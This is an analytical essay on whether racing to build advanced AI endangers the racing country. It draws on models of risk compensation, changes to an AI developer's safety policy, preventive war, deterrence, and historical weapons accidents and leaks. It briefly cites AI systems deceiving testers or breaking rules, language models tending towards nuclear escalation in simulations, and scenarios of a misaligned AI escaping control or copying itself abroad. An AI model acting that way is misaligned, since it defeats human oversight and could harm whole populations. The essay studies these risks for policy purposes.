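A government might hope to race while spending heavily on safety. Stafford and colleagues, in a study published by the research organisation GovAI, examined when this would succeed. In their model, two states compete to use a risky technology for a strategic advantage. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but carries the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both. Losing is bad for a state, but a disaster is always worse.

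In one model of a race between two states, making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, both states always use it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold off, and above 20% the leader can too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because both states would now be willing to use a technology they had been leaving unused. Economists call this risk compensation, and it is also why people sometimes drive faster in safer cars.

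Larger improvements reduce the overall risk, since the states eventually run out of precautions to abandon. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already using their most dangerous technology. But greater enmity never makes the race safer, and often makes it more dangerous. One of the most dangerous situations is when a state is behind, desperate to win, and just capable enough to do so by taking large risks.

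The researchers also considered disasters that harm only the state that causes them. Even when all the harm would fall on their own people, governments in the model took greater risks than they would have taken without a rival, because each feared losing. Safety research is valuable in both versions of the model, but a government that relies on it also needs a way to keep itself and its rival from using the added safety to go faster.

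### Has competition weakened companies' safety practices?

Some of the best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, a company that says it wants to lead the industry in safety. In 2023 it published a policy that sorted AI models by how dangerous they could be and specified safeguards for each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

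Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

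Under the July 2026 version of the policy, some of Anthropic's promises of what Carlsmith calls capability restraint depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to delay as needed to match them. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

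This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but competition was not the only cause. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. A developer with no rivals would have faced both problems. Anthropic also wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

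More recent events, however, show that a company under competitive pressure can still slow down, and that investors do not always punish it for doing so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next generation of AI by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

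Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can even improve safety. He says that when people choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's earlier policy seems to have had some influence on competitors in this way, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

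But Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and wants laws to restrain it. He has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. According to Nolan, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap roughly indicates how much caution a company may give up when its rivals aren't bound by the same rule, although a short trial might also be a sensible way to begin.

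The competition described so far is between companies, and several of them are in the same country, where the government could restrain them all with a single law. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is comparatively optimistic about such laws, because solving coordination problems is one of the main things states are for. But a government that is racing has a reason not to pass them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing state as having two priorities, which are to avoid rules that might slow its own developers and to slow down its rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win. When Anthropic explained its change of policy, it too complained that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Much of the harm from a national race may therefore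 come from leaving the race between companies unchecked.

Cases of AI systems deceiving their testers or breaking their rules show that developers cannot yet reliably control how their systems behave, which makes haste more dangerous. They don't show that haste caused the behaviour, because a developer with plenty of time might have used the same methods and got the same result. A comparison of developers under different amounts of pressure would be better evidence, as would a case where a company shortened its tests because a rival was about to release a model. The changes to Anthropic's policy come closer, because the company named competitors as a reason. But these are changes to what it promises, and it is hard to know how much more dangerous its models will be as a result.

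### How large is the added danger?

Supporters of fast development can reasonably answer the worry about time by arguing that safety research may itself depend on advanced AI. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to powerful ones, and powerful ones could do much of the research themselves. A country might therefore gain little by waiting.

This is a strong objection to stopping AI development early and hoping that safety researchers will solve the problem without better systems. It is a weaker defence of racing, because a developer can build a powerful system and study it for a long time before building the next. Carlsmith points out that even if AI systems do most of the safety research, it still matters how much time they have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better technical research would not keep AI from people who want to misuse it, or stop competing institutions from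 gradually handing over control to machines. Those problems also need laws and agreements, which take time to negotiate.

Carlsmith accepts that restraint also has dangers. If developers hold back for a while but the means of building stronger AI keep improving, a lot of progress might later arrive at once, in a society that has had no chance to adapt. Whether a slowdown makes people safer therefore depends on how it ends as well as how long it lasts.

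Other sceptics expect AI to change the world more slowly. Rendall and colleagues cite critics who argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect. They also describe *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, as possibly one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. If progress is slow, safety researchers will have more time at each level of capability, perhaps enough even during a race.

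Slow progress would also weaken the case for racing, since rivals would have time to catch up. In the two-government example, *g* and *h* would both shrink, and it is not obvious which would shrink more. Some accidents would still be likely, since a government can rush an unreliable AI system into a power grid or a weapon long before anyone builds superintelligence.

People who have thought hard about AI disagree widely about the danger. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the race between companies and countries makes large-scale risks to society nearly inevitable unless someone interrupts it. Amodei thinks that the right choices could make the risks very small, but that making them now requires the industry to slow down. The two disagree much less about whether racing makes AI more dangerous than about how dangerous it has to be.

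Surveys do not resolve how hard AI will be to control. In 2023, 2,778 experts collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of those surveyed gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. Forecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner. But these estimates concern speed, and someone who expects rapid progress may still think that AI will be easy to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the difficulty of preventing misalignment a hotly disputed question, partly because nobody can get decisive evidence until much more capable systems exist.

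This uncertainty affects *h* more than the direction of the argument. Suppose that a race doubles the chance of catastrophe. If the chance would otherwise be 0.1%, racing adds a tenth of a percentage point, which a government might accept for protection against a hostile rival. If it would otherwise be 10%, racing adds ten points, and few kinds of protection would be worth that. Two governments could therefore agree on how a race affects safety work and still disagree about whether they owe it to their people to stop.

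## Could an AI race bring war to the racing country?

A government could keep its own AI fully under control and still bring disaster on its people if the race led to war. In the two-government example, the risk of war would add to *h*, the risk of catastrophe that each government creates by accelerating. When *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, one extra point of war risk would cancel the safety a government gains for its people by accelerating.

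*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, contains conflicting views on how likely such a war is. Karl Mueller, a contributor, points out that the race would lead to war only if it gave some leader a motive to attack and deterrence failed, so that the leader decided an attack was worth its risks. He thinks discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the motive and neglect the decision.

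### Attacking before it is too late

A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects to be weaker later. Katzke and Futerman think an AI race could provoke one. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, they imagine Chinese planners who believe the United States is about to build superintelligence. If the superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China's leaders would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action.

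That action could fall short of all-out nuclear war. China could attack American data centres, chip factories and laboratories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would also want to avoid escalation.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race without a serious risk of war only if at least one of three conditions held:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do.
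- It can hide how far its project has got.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves.

Rivals who don't understand the stakes would have no reason to attack. But they would have no reason to race either, and the case for racing assumes that somebody else is racing. A government might still race because it expects its rival to recognize the stakes later and wants to finish first. Rendall and colleagues think political leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it, which would make an attack less likely for now, but a successful project would provide that evidence.

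The project looks hard to keep secret because it would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many well-known researchers, all of which foreign intelligence services can watch. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. But a project's progress may be easier to hide than its existence. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that much of the progress in AI lies in private code and data that outsiders struggle to assess. A rival might therefore know about the project without knowing how close it was to success, and attack too early or not at all.

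A rival that expects to win the race will probably not attack, but it will expect to win only if the race is close. Supporters of racing therefore can't assume both that the race will be close enough to prevent an attack and that their country's lead will be large enough to leave time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman's list seems to leave out the possibility that a rival knows it is losing and still does not attack, perhaps because it fears retaliation. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work through espionage, and try to use the technology better. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to exploit. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI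 rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of escalation at between one in three and even.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined the danger more systematically. They worked out which variables influence preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI lists the variables:

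- what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects
- how well an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

An attack is most likely when a rival's leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Much the same beliefs motivate racing, so a government that promotes them at home may also persuade its rival. As an example of a statement that would alarm China and Russia, Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the kind of dominance the United States had after the Soviet collapse.

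Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This could support either side of the argument. A country that won the race might be tempted to start a war its people would otherwise have avoided. But a country that held back might be attacked by a rival that won.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some researchers hope that the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from making such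 a bid.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. One of them later summarised their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can usually tell whether a nuclear attack has happened, but under MAIM it would have to guess whether a data centre was training an ordinary commercial model or the beginnings of a superintelligence.

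Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over a rival's AI programme. They cite a sceptical 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

These criticisms also weaken Katzke and Futerman's warning, since a state that cannot carry out MAIM will have similar trouble with any other preventive attack. But the criticisms apply mainly to large attacks. Mueller points out that hacking, sabotage and assassination can have very few downsides for the attacker, so a state may try them even when they probably won't work. They are also easier to deny, which makes them harder to deter with threats of retaliation. A racing country should perhaps expect small attacks more than a missile strike, with some risk that one of them will escalate.

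### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear powers rarely attack each other because each expects the other to strike back. They protect their ability to strike back by hiding some missiles in submarines and moving others on trucks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could help a country find these weapons and destroy them before anyone could fire them. Swarms of autonomous weapons might also disable the systems that leaders use to give orders. Other analysts fear a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

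A country that feared losing its weapons in this way would have reason to keep them ready for immediate launch and to treat ambiguous signals as an attack. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, the mere impression that a rival had such abilities could be enough.

The political scientist James Fearon, in his essay for the RAND collection, argues that AI is very unlikely to make a country safe from nuclear retaliation. He compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can usually win, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks an AI-driven economic boom would not change this.

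To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also make the task harder by using decoys or moving weapons at random, because no intelligence can predict a coin toss without the physical details. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put them in large lakes.

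Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. An enemy could overwhelm a defence with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by sending bombs in underwater drones or smuggling them into cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

This argument is persuasive because it depends on limits that greater intelligence would not remove. But several of the countermeasures would alarm the people they target. Deterrence might survive because a rival had hidden nuclear bombs in American cities, which would not make Americans safer. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive. They would also take time, and people who expect a decisive advantage usually expect it to arrive suddenly.

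Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a leader may believe that a rival will soon be capable of one. Mueller thinks such beliefs matter more than the real state of the technology. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will shoot first.

Defenders of racing cannot easily use Fearon's argument to dismiss the danger of war. If a nuclear-armed country can always protect itself against an AI-enabled rival, the United States has much less to fear from China reaching AGI first. Fearon concludes that this fear does not justify an intensive arms race. If he is right, *h* is lower in the two-government example because war is less likely, but *g*, the protection that racing was supposed to provide, is lower too.

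### Faster decisions and poor estimates

A race could also start a war that nobody planned. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the RAND collection, warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Each side's automated systems might respond to the other's so quickly that serious fighting began before any leader understood what was happening. Competition makes this more likely because a country that waits for human approval may fear losing to one that doesn't. Existing hotlines between governments might be too slow to help.

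Nuclear weapons are the worst case. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of them, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to launch, and a weaker country losing ground might want something similar. According to the news site Futurism, a senior American official has said the administration supports human control of nuclear weapons. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and communications.

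AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident. Brundage could reply that leaders in past crises had at least a little time to think, which automation might take away. Past wars are therefore a less reliable guide to fully automated forces, but they give good reason to doubt that a single malfunction would cause a war while people make the main decisions.

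People can also choose war because they have misjudged their chances of winning. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI abilities are imprecise and often misleading, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had compromised its weapons. But Fearon suggests that fear of hidden cyberattacks could make leaders less confident about starting any complicated operation, which would make war slightly less likely.

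Kreps goes further and argues that faster progress could make war less likely. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do or how they will react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker transition would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments avoid war by simulating how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade.

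However, Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power, and she admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage by revealing more than its rival. A race gives both sides a reason to conceal their work, so her argument supports fast, open development more than it supports racing. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the dangerous period will be short even without a race, and racing can shorten it only a little.

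### Taiwan

An AI race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Both racing countries would have another reason to accept a high risk of nuclear war, which Fearon describes as bidding high in an auction.

AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon says that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, although those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers are exposed to fire as they cross open ground. Mueller says that if a war over Taiwan began for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry. The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race, though,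 and a government that slowed its AI development would still have to manage it.

### Evidence from simulations

No country has yet had a decisive lead in AI, so researchers have used games to explore what might happen. In Intelligence Rising, players act for governments and companies racing to build transformative AI. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the results in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which Katzke and Futerman cite. Direct military conflict regularly broke out in the games when a country had fallen behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such a country would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty had already guaranteed its independence.

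These games are useful for finding ways a war could begin, but they can't show how likely one is. Players know from the start that transformative AI is coming, while real leaders may not believe it, and no one will die if a player chooses badly.

RAND has run exercises in which participants advised the American government after a development that might be AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean a military attack, but the exercises support the idea that belief in a decisive lead encourages haste, which leaves less time to check whether the threat is real.

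In another experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models make decisions for imaginary countries in simulated conflicts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the results as evidence that the models of the time tended worryingly towards nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what today's systems would do or whether a general would follow their advice. The study is better evidence that a military should test its AI in simulated crises before relying on it in a real one.

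### How much war risk should count?

Even a low probability of war can matter a great deal if the war might be nuclear. Suppose, in the two-government example, each government that accelerates adds half a point of war risk, raising *h* from 2 to 2.5. Accelerating still makes a government's own people safer, but only by half a point. If both governments accelerate, each country's people end up 5 points less safe than if neither had, up from 4 without the added war risk. A modest risk of war therefore strengthens the case for a joint agreement, but it may not be enough to show that a government should stop alone.

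Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI race is to bring war to the racing country. It seems reasonable to treat the risk as small while no country appears close to a decisive advantage, and to expect it to grow quickly if a country does appear close. Defenders of racing who are confident that AI will bring such an advantage should therefore worry more about war than people who doubt that it will.

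But a government can reduce the danger of war without slowing its AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rapid advances in a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to limit the pace of progress. If measures like these would prevent most of the possible wars, the danger of war is a reason to adopt them first, and a reason for restraint only to the extent that some danger would remain.

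## Do these dangers fall on compatriots as heavily as on foreigners?

A duty to protect compatriots is a reason to avoid a war or an AI disaster only if compatriots would be among the victims, though they don't have to suffer more than anyone else. If racing adds 2 percentage points to each American's risk of death, that increase is a reason under this duty for the US government not to race, whether Brazilians face one extra point or five. The comparison with foreigners matters because a government that can move a danger abroad can protect its own people without removing the danger.

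### Dangers that cross every border

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American nuclear bomb, calculated that an explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. The United States was building the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was developing one. Teller's calculations were wrong, but Stafford and colleagues report that the physicists went on worrying until the first test in 1945. They held the test anyway, though it would have killed Americans along with everyone else if Teller had been right.

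Human extinction caused by AI would also fall on compatriots as heavily as on foreigners, and a lasting loss of control probably would too. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence that escaped human control might dominate the world in place of the country that built it. If that country's people hoped the system would still favour them, they would be relying on the aims of a system its makers had failed to control.

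The risk from war is less evenly shared. In a nuclear war, the racing countries' cities would be the obvious targets, so their citizens would probably face a higher risk of death than people in neutral countries. But neutral countries would not be safe. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* discusses research suggesting that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate for years and kill most crops. It cites one estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman's own estimate is lower but still in the billions, and some researchers doubt that the climate would change so much. On any of the larger estimates, most of the dead would be foreigners, even though each American and Russian would have faced a higher risk.

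Governments can more easily keep the harm from smaller wars abroad. A conventional war over Taiwan would probably kill many Taiwanese before it reached the American mainland. During the Cold War, President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by mistake. Europeans would have been close to the first explosions, but a nuclear war might well have spread to the United States.

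### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) documented 66 deaths. They interviewed families, read gravestones and worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Nearly all of those they could place had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. The wind had blown steadily in that direction on 2 April. Sheep and cows died in villages further along the same line, up to 50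 kilometres away.

The Soviet Union had built its biological weapons programme for use against foreign enemies, but all the documented victims of this leak were in or near a Soviet city. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, which helped keep the harm local. A contagious disease might have travelled much further. In 1971, a Soviet field test at a biological weapons site in the Aral Sea caused an outbreak of smallpox that infected ten people and killed three. A misaligned AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be more like smallpox than anthrax, because it might do its first damage at home but could then spread abroad.

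The Soviet government did not become more open about its weapons after they harmed its own people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. The death toll is still uncertain. The government had failed in its duty to these citizens, but they could hardly hold it to that duty without knowing what had happened.

### Cyberweapons that came home

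The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying for the United States, found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. According to a 2019 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, the agency kept the flaw secret for more than five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it online.

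In 2017 North Korea used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about 200,000 organisations around the world, including British hospitals and German railways. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military (Fortune, 2017).

Russia used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies doing business there. It cost the American delivery company FedEx more than $400 million and the drug maker Merck $670 million. A Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals also lost the use of computer systems for surgery, cardiology and other essential services for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

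The NSA was only one cause of this damage. Many organisations had not installed a patch that Microsoft released before the attacks, and foreign governments chose to carry out the attacks. Americans were neither the first nor the worst affected. These attacks are good evidence that a government's own weapons can harm its citizens, but they don't suggest that citizens are in more danger than foreigners.

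Secret tools have continued to leak. In February 2026 an American court sentenced Peter Williams, a former manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he stole eight components of hacking tools and sold them to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. The tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices.

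In another case, Russian spies obtained an iPhone-hacking kit called Coruna and used it against Ukrainians. Chinese criminals later used it to steal money, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes an expert who thinks the kit was very likely American. Its first known victims after the leak were foreigners.

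AI systems could leak in the same way. Stafford and colleagues note that a thief who steals the code of a cyberweapon has the weapon itself, whereas the design of a physical weapon still has to be built, and the thief may lack the materials. A country that races to build cyberweapons therefore has to guard them from theft, and if it fails, its own hospitals and companies may be among the targets.

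### Fallout from nuclear tests

Between 1945 and 1962, the United States carried out 101 atmospheric nuclear tests in New Mexico and Nevada. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combined test records with weather data to estimate where the radioactive debris landed. They found that fallout from the first test, Trinity, reached 46 states within ten days.

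Some of the fallout was radioactive iodine, which cows took in from grass and children drank in milk. The iodine collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer there. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) estimates that the average American child received a thyroid dose of 6 to 14 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. In the 24 most contaminated counties, the average was 27 to 112 rad. IEER says the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, knew for most of the years of testing in Nevada that contaminated milk was dangerous.

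IEER has also estimated that fallout would cause about 80,000 cancers among Americans, about 17,000 of them fatal. These figures rely partly on a government study that included fallout from other countries' tests, so American tests would not account for all of the cases. The Soviet Union also exposed its own people, carrying out more than 100 atmospheric tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1962, according to *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout*.

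Alarm about fallout at home helped end these tests. Scientists in St Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them, and in 1961 thousands of American women demonstrated against testing. In July 1963 President Kennedy gave four reasons for supporting a test ban, and one was to free people from the dangers of fallout. The following month, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

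The governments had motives besides fear for their own citizens. The Cuban missile crisis had made both superpowers more interested in reducing tension, and they already knew how to test underground, which the treaty still allowed as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. Concern for compatriots therefore helped to stop the most visible harm to them, but the arms race continued.

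### When a government can move the harm

The United States tested its largest nuclear bombs in the Pacific. *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* (Simon, Bouville and colleagues) reconstructs the doses that islanders received from tests at Bikini and Enewetak between 1946 and 1958. The worst exposures came from Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports that screening 3,709 islanders born before that test found 30 thyroid cancers. Radiation may not have caused all of them, since some people develop thyroid cancer anyway.

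The islanders were not American citizens, but the United States governed the islands as a trustee for the United Nations. Goodin holds that special duties come from making particular states responsible for particular people. On that view, the United States owed the islanders protection too, a duty that a government concerned only with its citizens would have overlooked.

France did not sign the 1963 treaty and tested bombs in the atmosphere over French Polynesia from 1966 to 1974. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* estimates that the tests will have caused 29 thyroid cancers, with a range from 8 to 97, in addition to about 1,500 expected among the same people without the tests. These people were French citizens, so France was endangering compatriots, though they lived on the other side of the world from Paris. A government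 owes protection to each of its citizens but may find that duty easier to neglect when the victims are few and far away.

A government concerned only with its compatriots has reason to hold back only where it cannot shift the harm onto someone else. In the earlier two-government example with *g* = 3 and *h* = 4, accelerating made the government's own people 1 point less safe. If the government can move half of the danger it creates to other countries, its own people face only 2 of the 4 points, so accelerating makes them 1 point safer. The duty to compatriots then favours racing, even if the total danger to the world is no smaller.

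A government could shift some of the dangers of AI onto foreigners. For example, it could try out unreliable autonomous weapons in wars abroad, or let foreign cities be the first to use an untested system to control their electricity. But extinction or a worldwide loss of control would harm its own citizens too. The argument that a government's duty to its citizens forbids an AI race is therefore strongest for the worst dangers.

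### How much should a state pay to protect its own people?

Governments already decide how much to spend on saving their citizens' lives. American agencies study what people will pay for safer products, or how much extra employers must pay workers to do dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million and could expect to save one life. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use a figure close to $10 million.

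A policy that cuts the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for 340 million people saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person, which is about 12% of what the average American produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious version of this calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if everyone were equally at risk, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in one. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would therefore save at least 181,500 Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

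Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think the package would probably reduce the risk by more than their minimum estimate. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely, which would make the package worth more than five times its cost. They conclude that even entirely selfish Americans should want their government to spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

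Governments could justify spending even more if they cooperated. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone. But it would also protect people in other countries, so several governments could share the cost and each get good value for its own citizens.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) considers AI on its own. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, its annual economic output, to limit a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. His central case assumes that there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, that unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable part.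 The table shows the optimal spending in his model when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. None of these results gives any weight to future generations.

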